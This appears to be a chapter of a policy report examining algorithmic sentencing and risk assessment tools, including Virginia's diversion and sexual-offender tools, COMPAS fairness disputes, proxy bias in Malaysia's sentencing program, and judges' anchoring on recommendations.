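In 1994 the legislature asked the commission to study whether a statistical tool could identify the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders heading for custody, so that courts could punish them in another way. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *2014 Virginia Code* (2014), required a tool that would predict the relative risk that an offender "will become a threat to public safety". Some courts began testing it in 1997, and in July 2002 the commission extended it to all felony drug, fraud and larceny (theft) cases. After a new study of reoffending between 2010 and 2012, the commission recommended splitting the tool into one version for drug offenders and another for fraud and larceny, because separate versions predicted better.

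A flow chart in *Risk Assessment A New Approach to Sentencing Non Violent Offenders* shows that the risk form comes after the ordinary guidelines. The person preparing the worksheets first finds out whether the guidelines recommend probation, jail or prison. If they recommend probation, the process stops, because there is no jail or prison term to divert the offender from. If they recommend jail or prison, the preparer adds up the risk score, and a low enough total changes the recommendation to an alternative punishment.

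A presentation by Rick Kern, a former director of the commission, shows the cut-off in one version of the form. The form recommended an alternative for offenders with 35 points or fewer, but not for those with 36. That one point reversed the recommendation, even though it makes almost no difference to the estimated risk.

The commission excludes some people whatever their score: those with a current or past conviction for a violent felony, those who distributed an ounce or more of cocaine, and those whose crime carries a mandatory minimum term. In the year to June 2025, only about 40% of nonviolent offenders were eligible. The commission received risk forms for 4,225 people, and the tool recommended an alternative for 49% of them. Judges imposed one in just under half of those cases.

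| Offence | Cases | Alternative, as recommended | Within the ordinary range | Below the recommendation | Above the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 3,111 | 25.1% | 63.4% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Fraud | 379 | 34.0% | 55.2% | 7.7% | 3.2% |
| Larceny | 735 | 15.8% | 71.7% | 6.4% | 6.1% |

Judges imposed about 49% of the alternatives that the tool recommended in these cases. This is a better measure of the tool's influence than the 88% rate of agreement with the guidelines that the commission reports. The commission counts a case as agreement even if the tool recommends treatment and the judge instead imposes a prison term within the ordinary range. Judges could have rejected every recommended alternative and sentenced all those people within the ordinary range, and the agreement rate would still have been 88%.

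An alternative to prison can also include custody. In about a third of the cases where judges followed the recommendation, the offender went to jail for less than a year instead of prison. In 16%, the sentence included time already spent in custody. About 53% received a good behaviour condition, 51% supervised probation and 28% treatment for substance abuse. These categories overlap because a judge can combine measures. Drug offenders make up almost three-quarters of the people assessed, so the treatment figure is low if the aim was to deal with addiction outside prison. However, some of them may have had no addiction to treat, because the group includes people who sold drugs.

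Judges imposed a recommended alternative on about 24% of the people assessed. This is close to the legislature's 25%, but only a minority of nonviolent offenders were assessed. Those given an alternative make up about a tenth of all nonviolent offenders, a group that includes people for whom the guidelines already recommended probation. Some of those given an alternative would probably have avoided prison without the tool, so it diverted fewer people than these figures suggest.

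Earlier research also found a gap between recommendation and sentence. In 2018 the University of Virginia School of Law published two studies by law professor Brandon Garrett and other researchers, one on how the tool worked and the other on how judges saw it. Their main finding, according to Associated Press' *Reports* (2018), was that thousands of low-risk offenders had not received alternative sentences.

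A judge may reject an alternative to prison because he thinks the crime deserves prison, even if the offender's risk score is low. He may also have no program to send the offender to, in which case he cannot follow a recommendation for treatment, however accurate the score. The commission warns that alternative programs are not available everywhere in Virginia, and that courts with better access to them may therefore sentence below the guidelines more often. Agreement with the guidelines for all crimes was 63% in the Arlington area, the lowest in the state, and about 89% in the Bristol area.

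### The tool for sexual offenders

In 1999, Virginia's legislature requested a tool for sexual offenders. The commission studied people convicted of sexual felonies in the state and looked for factors associated with a later arrest. It gave each factor points according to its weight in the statistical model, as the Court of Appeals of Virginia (2004) explained in an appeal over the tool. The commission added the tool to the guidelines on 1 July 2001.

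A score below 28 does not change the guidelines' recommendation. At 28 or more, the guidelines always recommend prison, and the upper end of the range rises in three steps. The table applies these steps to the range in the 2004 appeal, which was 7 to 16 months before adjustment.

| Score | Increase in the upper end | A range of 7–16 months becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 28 | None | 7–16 months |
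| 28–33 | 50% | 7–24 months |
| 34–43 | 100% | 7–32 months |
| 44 or more | 300% | 7–64 months |

The lower end and the midpoint stay where they were. One judge could therefore give a man with 44 points 10 months and another could give him 60, and neither would be departing from the guidelines. The commission says the wider range gives judges flexibility to consider risk along with the circumstances of the case. It also means judges get the least help from the guidelines with the offenders who score highest.

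The adjustment for sexual offenders can only increase a sentence, so one with a very low score gets no reduction, while a drug offender with a low score may avoid prison. This is a policy choice that the statistics do not require. If high risk justifies a longer sentence, low risk equally justifies a shorter one, unless the legislature thinks the crime itself already deserves the full range.

Judges rarely used the extended part of the sentencing range in the year to June 2025. The tool applied to 253 people sentenced under the sexual assault guideline. Of these, 72 scored 28 or more, and eight of those 72 received a sentence in the extended part of the range. Of 188 people sentenced under the rape guideline, which also covers forcible sodomy and penetration with an object, 61 scored 28 or more, and none of them received a sentence in the extended part.

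A comparison with people who scored below 28 is more revealing. The next table includes everyone whose sentence was above the ordinary range, whether or not a high score had extended it. The numbers of people come from the commission's percentages.

| Guideline | Risk score | Offenders | Sentenced above the ordinary range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault | Below 28 | 181 | 42 (23%) |
| Sexual assault | 28 or more | 72 | 12 (17%) |
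| Rape | Below 28 | 127 | 13 (10%) |
| Rape | 28 or more | 61 | 6 (10%) |

Judges seem to have exceeded the ordinary range mainly for reasons other than the score. In rape cases, people with high scores received unusually long sentences as often as others did, and in sexual assault cases somewhat less often, though with so few people the difference may be chance. If judges had been using high scores to justify these sentences, people with high scores should have received them more often.

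This does not prove that the score had no effect. High scorers are likely to have worse criminal records, and the guidelines already recommend longer terms for people with violent records, so judges may have found the ordinary range high enough. The score may also have led some judges to choose a longer term within that range, or prison instead of jail. The commission's counts show only whether a sentence was inside or outside the range, so they cannot show either effect.

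Judges used the extended part of the range more often in past rape cases. According to Commission figures, 12 of 72 rape offenders with a raised risk level were sentenced in that part in fiscal year 2013, compared with none of 61 in 2025. Two years are not enough to establish a steady decline, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Both tools were in use in the year to June 2025. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission then changed the guidelines for people sentenced from 1 July 2025, and its *What's New* page now offers the 27th edition of its manual. The cut-offs for sexual offenders given above come from the 2025 report.

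### Why it is hard to predict something rare

Extending a man's sentence because he is likely to reoffend makes sense only if the prediction is good. Good predictions are difficult for sexual offences, even with a reasonably accurate tool, because the accuracy of a warning depends on how common reoffending is.

Suppose that 1,000 men leave prison after serving sentences for sexual offences, and that 100 of them will commit another. A tool correctly flags 70% of the men who will reoffend and correctly clears 70% of those who will not. It therefore flags 70 of the 100 reoffenders and 270 (30%) of the other 900 men. Of the 340 men it flags, about 21% will reoffend and 79% are false alarms.

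In general, if *r* is the share of people who reoffend, *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and *c* the share of other people whom it clears, the share of flagged people who reoffend is:

*sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*))

The next table keeps the tool's accuracy at 70% for both groups and changes only how common reoffending is.

| Share of all offenders who reoffend | Share of flagged offenders who reoffend |
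|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 40% | 61% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 5% | 11% |

A tool with the same accuracy is therefore far more useful for predicting common offences than rare ones. A judge who knew only that it was "70% accurate" might assume that a flagged man had a 70% chance of reoffending. That would be true only if half of all the men assessed reoffended.

The tool in the example still provides information. Of the 660 men it clears, 30 reoffend, fewer than 5%. The flagged men are more than four times as likely to reoffend as the cleared men, and twice as likely as the group as a whole. A parole service with limited treatment places could reasonably offer them to the flagged men first, because a mistake would waste only a place on a course. If a court used the flag to add two years in prison, about four in five of the men who served the extra time would not have reoffended.

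The simplest measure of performance, the share of all predictions that are correct, hides this problem. In the example, the tool's predictions are correct for 700 of the 1,000 men. Predicting that nobody will reoffend would be correct for about 900 of them, but useless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point with a reoffending rate below 5%, where that prediction would be correct more than 95% of the time.

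Researchers often use a measure called the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2012 analysis that combined 68 studies from thirteen countries. The average AUC was 0.66 for crime in general, 0.72 for violent crime and 0.74 for sexual offences. The margin of error for sexual offences ran from 0.66 to 0.77.

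At an AUC of 0.74, the reoffender has the higher score in about three of every four such pairs. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this is equivalent to being right for about 68% of reoffenders and 68% of the rest, a little worse than in the example. If 10% of people reoffended, about 19% of those flagged by such a tool would reoffend. Sexual offending had the highest AUC of the three, but warnings about it are not necessarily the most reliable, because a warning's reliability depends on how common reoffending is and the AUC does not.

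A court can make warnings more reliable by raising the cut-off so that the tool flags only the people with the highest scores, but the tool will then miss more of the people who do reoffend. How many men should serve extra time to prevent one further offence cannot be settled by calculation, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of cut-off as a question of values. Virginia made such value judgments when it set its cut-offs at 28, 34 and 44 points and attached increases of 50%, 100% and 300% to them.

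To judge those numbers, a court would need to know what share of people with each score went on to reoffend. The annual report sets out how each score changes the range but does not give these shares alongside. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that few studies of risk assessment tools test whether, for example, about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend.

The commission designed its tool to predict a new arrest for a sexual offence or any other crime against a person. Including the other crimes makes the event more common and therefore easier to predict, but a high score may not indicate a high risk of another sexual offence. A man may score 34 because men like him often get into fights, and the top of his sentencing range for a sexual offence will still double.

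An arrest is also an imperfect sign of a crime. Police arrest some innocent people, and many sexual offences never lead to an arrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that arrest data partly reflect racial disparities in the justice system, not only differences in actual risk. Some men counted as false alarms may therefore have reoffended without being caught, and some counted as correct predictions may have been wrongly arrested. The arrest data don't show how many there are of each.

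### Did the tools change sentences or reduce reoffending?

How often judges follow a recommendation does not show whether it did any good. Simply comparing the reoffending rates of diverted and imprisoned offenders would be misleading, because judges choose whom to divert. If they choose the people who seem least likely to reoffend, the diverted group will reoffend less even if diversion has no effect.

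The cut-off offers a way around this. People with 35 and 36 points on the older form were almost equally risky, but only those with 35 got a recommendation for an alternative. If many more of the people with 35 points avoided prison, and they reoffended no more than those with 36, the diversion was probably safe. The comparison needs thousands of individual records with scores. Virginia is unusually well placed to supply them because the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission publishes case data, which it explains in *Sentencing Guidelines Data*.

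*Offender Risk Assessment in Virginia* (Ostrom, Kleiman and Cheesman, 2002) is an early evaluation of the drug and property tool in the courts that tested it. The evaluators planned three stages to examine how the reform worked, what happened to diverted offenders, and whether the benefits exceeded the costs. The commission describes the evaluation as independent, but the title page lists the commission as a partner in the grant, along with the National Center for State Courts, where the evaluators worked. The evaluation found that people convicted of larceny were the most likely of the nonviolent offenders to reoffend, which helps explain why the tool recommends alternatives less often for them than for drug offenders.

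The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later studied Virginia's use of risk assessment in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). They found that the scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

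Their results fit the wider research. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have had "at most modest effects" on sentencing and pretrial release decisions. Judges often override the tools, and there is little evidence on when this makes decisions better or worse. Most of the studies are from the United States, so the effects could differ in a country where judges have less freedom to depart from guidelines or less experience with them.

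Stevenson and Doleac attribute part of the disappointing result to how judges treat young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth is one of the strongest reasons for a high score, but judges have long treated it as a mitigating factor because they consider young people less to blame. A judge may believe the prediction behind a 19-year-old's high score and still pass a lighter sentence. Someone who looked only at reoffending would count that as an error, although the judge may have been applying a different purpose of sentencing. Removing age from the score would bring the tool closer to how judges assess blame but make its predictions less accurate.

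## Are the recommendations fair?

The courts of Sabah and Sarawak adopted their program to make sentences consistent across similar cases. A just sentence must also be right for the offence and the offender. If every magistrate in a state gave two years in prison to first offenders who deserved a fine, the sentences would be consistent but unjust.

Averaging past sentences removes some of the errors in them. One magistrate is tired, another has just heard a persuasive lawyer, and over thousands of cases such influences lengthen sentences about as often as they shorten them. But errors that most judges share remain in the average. If most magistrates give foreigners an extra month, the average sentence for foreigners is a month longer, and nothing in the data shows whether courts had a good reason for adding it. Elizabeth Tiarks made this objection to Freiberger, asking "why would we train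 our algorithms on problematic decisions" if judges' decisions are the problem.

Written rules can be consistent and still be unfair. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines for US federal courts, distinguishes discrimination from adverse impact, where a rule weighs more heavily on one group even if nobody intended it to. Its example is crack cocaine. Federal law punished crack far more severely than the same weight of powder cocaine, and most people convicted of crack offences were Black, so courts could apply the rule identically to everyone and still produce a large racial gap in sentences. The Commission thought such a gap was a reason to ask whether the rule was necessary and effective. Developers can ask the same about each fact a sentencing program uses.

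### How employment can stand in for race

Removing race from a program, as Sarawak Information Systems said it had done, leaves other facts that carry information about race. Suppose a program's data contain 1,000 past defendants in two ethnic groups of 500. All were equally culpable, but courts gave the first group 12 months on average and the second group 10, regardless of employment. Unemployment was 80% in the first group and 40% in the second. The developers delete the defendants' ethnicity, leaving employment as the program's only input.

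| | First group (12 months) | Second group (10 months) | Average past sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 400 | 200 | 11.33 months |
| Employed | 100 | 300 | 10.5 months |

The program recommends 11.33 months for anyone without a job, which is the average for unemployed people: (400 × 12 + 200 × 10) / 600. It recommends 10.5 months for anyone with a job. Because more of the first group are unemployed, their recommendations average 11.17 months, against 10.83 for the second group, so a gap of a third of a month remains.

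Deleting ethnicity narrowed the gap, which had been two months. But the program now adds 25 days to a sentence if the offender is unemployed, although no judge in the example punished anyone for being out of work. The judges would have given an unemployed man in the second group 10 months, while the program recommends 11.33.

How much of the gap survives depends on how closely the remaining input follows group membership. For two groups of equal size, the surviving share is:

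(*p*₁ − *p*₂)² / 4*p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group who are unemployed, and *p* is the share of everyone who is unemployed. In the example, this is 0.16 / 0.96, or one-sixth. If 95% of one group and 5% of the other had some characteristic, the surviving share would be 81%, and the gap would be 1.62 months.

Nationality could be a close proxy for ethnicity in a place where one ethnic group consists largely of foreigners. Malaysia's program uses nationality, employment and marital status as inputs, and the three together may identify a person's background better than any one of them. Each could also have a legitimate use. A defendant with a job can pay a fine, and one with a family may have more reason to stay out of trouble. The program learns only that sentences differed, so it cannot separate these reasons from prejudice. If few past defendants came from a particular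 country, one severe magistrate could also determine what the program recommends for the next person from there. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) calls for programs to report greater uncertainty when they have few similar cases.

Moore and colleagues also suggest that AI could reduce bias if developers left out inputs that correlate with race or income. In the example, a program without the employment input would recommend 11 months for everyone, which would remove both the ethnic gap and the penalty for unemployment. But some correlated inputs, such as which drug was trafficked, are too important to leave out. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, Black people made up 39% of those sentenced in US federal courts for fentanyl trafficking in fiscal year 2025, but 26% of those sentenced for methamphetamine trafficking.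 A program that treats the two drugs differently will therefore affect racial groups differently.

Another repair is to keep ethnicity in the data during training. The program would then find that employment makes no difference within either group, and the developers could set it to recommend the average of the two groups' sentences for everyone. This also produces 11 months for all 1,000 people, but developers cannot do it if they have already deleted ethnicity. Neither repair shows that 11 months is right, because if the second group's 10 months was the proper sentence, everyone now gets a month too much.

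A proxy may also work differently in different places. Moore and colleagues warn that a tool can be racially biased in one city but not in another. Their warning matters in Peninsular Malaysia because the recommendations there were based on cases from Sabah and Sarawak. If both groups in the example had the same unemployment rate in a Peninsular town, the program would produce no gap between them, but it would still add 25 days to the sentence of each offender without a job.

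### Official figures on drug sentences

In England and Wales, ethnic gaps in imprisonment are wider for drug offences than for sexual or violent ones. The next table uses 2024 figures from the Ministry of Justice's *Statistics on Ethnicity and the Criminal Justice System, 2024* (2025) to show how much more likely each group was than White offenders to go to prison immediately after conviction.

| Ethnic group | Drug offences | Sexual offences |
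|---|---|---|
| Asian | 58% | 13% |
| Black | 44% | 22% |
| Mixed | 26% | 25% |
| Other | 89% | 30% |

These gaps look small beside the Lammy review's 240%, partly because that figure compared odds, and a gap in odds is always larger than the same gap in probabilities. The gaps for sexual offences are also new, since the ministry found no significant ones between 2020 and 2023.

The table does not adjust for differences between cases. If courts convict more dealers in one group and more users in another, the first group will go to prison more often even if sentencing is fair. The ministry therefore fitted a statistical model to sentences from 2020 to 2024, adjusting for the exact offence, the court, the plea, the year, and the offender's age and sex. Most of the gaps for drug offences remained. For a 30-year-old man who pleaded guilty to possessing cannabis at a particular Crown Court in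 2024, the estimated chance of prison was 18% if he was White British, 20% if he was Indian, 23% if he was Pakistani, 55% if he was from "any other White background" and 62% if he was Chinese.

The figure for White men who are not British suggests that colour does not explain the whole difference. Foreign nationality may play a part, as may circumstances that the data do not record, such as work on a cannabis farm. The model also leaves out previous convictions, how early the person pleaded guilty, and other aggravating and mitigating factors, and 28% of the original records did not give the person's ethnicity. The ministry warns against treating the differences as evidence of bias, but a program trained on English drug sentences and given the same facts would learn the same pattern.

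Broad ethnic categories can hide much of this pattern. ADR UK's *Ethnic inequalities in the criminal justice system*, from a programme that gives researchers access to linked government data, reports disparities among smaller groups that earlier work had missed. In the Ministry of Justice's *Statistics on Ethnicity and the Criminal Justice System, 2022* (2024), Asian drug offenders as a whole had 17% higher odds of prison than White offenders. Chinese offenders had almost eight times the odds of White British offenders, while Indian offenders' odds were not significantly different from those of White British offenders. A developer who checked a program's recommendations only for "Asian" defendants would miss these differences between groups.

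The result of a fairness check also depends on whether the developer looks at the decision to imprison or the length of the prison term. In US federal courts between 2017 and 2021, Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than White men, and Hispanic men 11.2% longer, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. Most of the difference came from the decision to imprison, so a comparison of prison terms alone would have missed most of it. Length matters more for rape, because even the lowest English sentencing range starts at four years. The English figures show no significant ethnic difference in the length of prison terms for sexual offences as a whole.

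### How cases get into the data

Police decisions shape drug data before any judge is involved. Black people made up 4% of the population of England and Wales but 13% of those whom police stopped and searched in the year to March 2025. Suspicion of drugs was the most common reason for searches in every ethnic group. According to the Ministry of Justice, drug offences accounted for 29% of Black offenders' convictions in 2024 and 15% of White offenders'. In an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, a website about the UK Parliament, a minister accepted that Black people were over-represented among those in prison for a first drug offence, and said that the main causes arose before prosecution.

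More searches in one district put more of its residents in the data, but this alone does not lengthen the recommended sentence, because the program works from averages. Searches can still lengthen it indirectly, through criminal records. Suppose two men use the same drug equally often, but where they live gives one a 10% chance of being caught each year and the other a 2% chance. After five years, the first man has a 41% chance of at least one conviction and the second about 10%. If the program recommends longer sentences for people with previous convictions, the first man can expect a longer sentence for the same behaviour.

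Previous convictions are therefore a proxy for where police search, even though almost everyone accepts them as a reason for a heavier sentence. This also makes the official statistics harder to interpret. The Sentencing Academy's *Ethnicity and Custodial Sentencing, 2009-19* rightly warns that many reports on disparity take no account of criminal records or guilty pleas. But accounting for records means treating any effect of unequal searching on them as a legitimate reason for a longer sentence, which removes part of the disparity from the results.

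A rape enters the sentencing data only if someone reports it, prosecutors bring a charge and the court convicts. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 rapes leave a visible injury and that, because the evidence is stronger, 10% of these end in conviction, compared with 2% of the other 800. The data then contain 20 cases with a visible injury and 16 without, so 56% of the recorded cases involve a visible injury, but only 20% of the rapes did.

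This harms sentence recommendations less than it might seem, because the program also deals only with people whom a court has convicted. It becomes a problem when the pattern of convictions changes. If prosecutors begin to win many more cases without a visible injury, the program will have few earlier ones to compare them with. If the form does not record injury, the program will recommend the old average for everyone. If past sentences were 12 years with an injury and 9 without, that average would be 10.7 years, which is too high for most of the new cases by the courts' past standards.

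### Fairness to victims

A recommendation can also be unfair to the victim, for example when Malaysia's program reduces a rape victim's distress to a yes/no question. Suppose courts gave 14 years in the 20% of past "yes" cases where the harm was severe, and 10 years in the other 80%, where it was less severe. The program recommends the average of 10.8 years for all of them. This is 0.8 years more than courts gave in the less severe cases and 3.2 years less than in the severe ones. The rarer severe harm is, the less it affects the average, so the recommendation is furthest from past practice for the victims who suffered most.

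The answer entered on the form may also be wrong for some victims. A woman who gives evidence calmly, or who never saw a doctor, may have suffered as much as one who wept in court. If a court expected proof of distress before anyone entered "yes", it would reverse the English guideline's assumption of harm, and victims could feel pressure to display their suffering.

Past courts may also have undervalued the harm to some victims. Suppose they gave 11 years when the rapist was a stranger and 8 when the victim knew him, although the harm was similar. If the form records the relationship, the program will keep recommending three years less for men who rape women they know. If the form omits it, the program will recommend something between 8 and 11 years in both kinds of case.

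### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about fairness in this field concerned COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that US courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, published an analysis of its scores. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a higher-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, defended COMPAS with a different test, predictive parity, which a tool passes if the people it flags as high-risk reoffend at the same rate in each group.

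A tool can pass Northpointe's test and fail ProPublica's. By the end of 2016, ProPublica was reporting that researchers considered such disparities mathematically inevitable. They arise because the base rate, the share of people who reoffend, differs between groups. In both groups in the next table, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
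|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Will reoffend and flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but will not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who will not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway. If *r* is the base rate, *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, the false positive rate is:

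*s* × *r* / (1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*

When *s* and *v* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the tool never raises a false alarm. The developers could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% while still flagging 60% of its reoffenders. Only about 86 people in that group would then be wrongly flagged, but a flag would mean a 78% chance of reoffending in that group and a 60% chance in the other.

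A defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, which is his chance of being wrongly flagged. A judge looking at a flag needs to know how often flagged people reoffend. There is no mathematical way to decide which measure should have priority.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai question the premise that base rates differ. They say there is no reliable evidence that Black people in the United States commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, because the data cover arrests rather than offending. They also put COMPAS's maximum accuracy at around 65%, about the same as predictions by people with no expertise in criminal justice.

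### Why recommended sentences are different

The COMPAS dispute concerns predictions that can be checked, because a person is either arrested again or not. No later event can show that nine months was the correct sentence for possessing 0.16 grammes of methamphetamine. A sentence recommendation therefore has no false positives in this sense and no base rate, so the mathematical result does not apply to it directly.

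A different conflict does apply, between accuracy and equal treatment, because accuracy for a sentencing program usually means matching past sentences. In the employment example, a program given each defendant's ethnic group would recommend 12 months for one group and 10 for the other, matching the past averages exactly. A program given only employment status would miss them by 0.83 months on average, and one that recommended 11 months for everyone would miss by one month. All the defendants were equally culpable, so only the last and least accurate program treats them equally. A developer who chose on accuracy alone would pick the first, which discriminates most.

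In a related argument about risk assessment, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai respond to critics of fairness rules who say that forcing a tool to treat groups alike makes its predictions worse, so that courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. They argue that this harm is overstated because researchers measure it with arrests. If 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in the first group and half in the second, the arrest data will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. A tool that gives the first group higher scores will then look more accurate than one that scores both groups alike, although the two groups are equally likely to reoffend.

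To find out whether race affected COMPAS scores, they compared Black people in ProPublica's data with others who had similar recorded characteristics. One method paired similar people, and another gave more weight to kinds of people who were under-represented in one group. Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people, depending on the method, and Hispanic people's were 5% to 9% higher. They also found that common statistical models trained on the data increased the bias.

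Their argument about what is lost by equalising the scores is sound where unequal policing explains the difference in arrests. Where one group really reoffends more, equalising the scores loses some real information, and arrest data cannot show how much of a difference comes from policing and how much from reoffending. Their comparisons also adjust only for what the data record, so an unrecorded difference between the groups could account for part of the 12% to 19%. The argument is stronger for sentence recommendations. Arrests are at least meant to indicate crime, whereas a past sentence is only what a judge decided, and matching it less closely is no loss if the judge was wrong.

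### Compared with human judges

Any bias that a program learns from past sentences was already in the judges' decisions, so it is reasonable to compare the program with judges rather than with perfect fairness. In the employment example, the judges' sentences differed by two months between equally culpable groups, while the program's recommendations differed by a third of a month. Even if judges moved only halfway from their usual sentences to the recommended ones, the gap would fall to about 1.2 months.

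But a program can also enlarge the gap it learned. Suppose courts imprison 55% of one group and 45% of another, and the program can tell the groups apart from its inputs. If it recommends whichever outcome is most likely, it will recommend prison for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, turning a gap of 10 percentage points into one of 100. In Malaysia's first case, the program recommended nine months with a probability of 52.56%, which would be consistent with picking the most likely outcome. If it works this way, small differences in past sentencing could become large differences in its recommendations.

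It is hard to know how biased judges are. Freiberger describes a 2011 study which found that Israeli parole decisions were much more lenient at the start of a session than just before a break. Many people concluded that hungry judges are harsh, but the same pattern could arise if courts schedule simple cases with little to be said in mitigation for the end of a session, to avoid running late. Tiarks thinks measuring judges' bias properly is especially important if that bias is the main reason for bringing in AI.

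The same gap weakens some of the criticism of software. Legal Futures' *AI tools “too biased” for sentencing decisions* covers a report on risk assessment tools in the United States by the Partnership on AI, a group of technology companies and research organisations. An "overwhelming majority" of the experts who contributed agreed that the tools were not ready to be used in decisions to imprison people. This is a good reason not to rely on the tools, but it does not show that judges are fairer without them.

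Bias in a program spreads further than bias in a judge. A prejudiced magistrate harms the defendants who come before him, but his colleagues may not share the prejudice. If a program adds 25 days for unemployment, it does so in every courtroom that uses it. However, a program's bias is easier to measure because a tester can rerun a case with one fact changed, whereas a judge cannot consider a case afresh after passing sentence.

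## Does a judge's power to overrule the system protect the defendant?

A biased recommendation does a defendant no harm if the judge sees that it is wrong and ignores it. Malaysia relies on this argument when it calls its program's output a non-binding guideline. Judges there can still pass any sentence the law allowed before the software was introduced, but seeing a recommendation may change which sentence they choose.

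The public seems reassured by a judge's power to overrule the system, however little the judge does. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. People thought the algorithm was less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer closed the gap, even when the reviewer scrutinised the recommendation only minimally. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Public opinion is therefore unlikely to push courts to make the review serious.

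### What a judge needs in order to disagree

To make good use of the power to overrule the system, a judge needs time to examine the case, enough information to see where its recommendation goes wrong, their own view to compare with the recommendation, and no reason to fear departing from it.

The Malaysian courts wanted their program partly to save the time that magistrates spent reading earlier decisions. Magistrates save that time only if they stop reading the decisions, which leaves them with less to test the program's recommendation against. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point that an AI tool can increase probation officers' workload if they have to check its output carefully. Time pressure also makes a recommendation more influential. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology,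 participants' estimates moved towards the program's, and time pressure strengthened the effect. Pathology is very different from sentencing, but magistrates in a busy court are also short of time.

A harder problem is that the judge may not have the information needed to check the system's recommendation. For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. One participant said that judges "have to check everything that goes out in their name". A judge can check an AI summary by reading the original documents. To check a recommended sentence of nine months, the judge would need to see the past cases behind it and how the program weighed them, but the details of Malaysia's model are confidential.

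In China, judges may also have reason to fear departing, even if they still have the legal power to do so. The Diplomat (2019) described an "abnormal judgment warning" that some courts were developing. If a sentence differed significantly from those in similar cases, the system would alert the judge's superiors, who could then start supervising him. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic control and judicial conformity* (2026) reports that Chinese judges must now search for similar cases that an algorithm selects. It quotes a provincial court describing this as a change from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

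Fear of blame can discourage judges from departing from a recommendation, even without a formal penalty. In Kentucky, bail judges already had a score for the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, while the scoring stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used high-risk defendants as a comparison group and found that decisions without money bail became 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants. After allowing for the fact that some judges may have ignored the scores before the policy, Albright put the effect of the recommendation alone at 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, although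 judges learned nothing new about them from the score.

Albright argues that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame with its designers if the defendant commits another crime. Kentucky's recommendations were lenient, so this incentive to follow them helped defendants. The same incentive would hurt a defendant if the program recommended nine months and the magistrate was considering a bond, because a magistrate who chose the bond would take the blame alone if the defendant reoffended.

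### Anchoring and automation bias

A judge can give a recommendation too much weight in two ways. Suppose a man should get about six months, but a clerk wrongly enters a previous conviction and the program recommends ten. The judge shows automation bias if he trusts the program and imposes ten months without rereading the file. He shows anchoring if he reads the file, finds the mistake and knows that ten is too high, but still imposes seven or eight because the recommendation influenced him.

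Giving judges more time and a duty to check the system's output should reduce automation bias, which occurs when they accept the output without checking it. These measures do less to reduce anchoring, because judges have already seen the system's number by the time they check it.

Anchoring affects experienced lawyers even when the number is obviously meaningless. In three studies reported in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), legal professionals chose a sentence after encountering a demand for a particular one. In one study the demand came from an irrelevant source, in another the researchers told participants it was random, and in the third participants threw dice to produce it. Sentences moved towards the demand in all three, and expertise did not reduce the effect. According to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, the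 offender in one such experiment was a shoplifter caught for the twelfth time. Englich and colleagues think that a number brings to mind the arguments that support it. A magistrate who has just seen "ten months" may think more readily of how common the drug is than of how little of it the man had.

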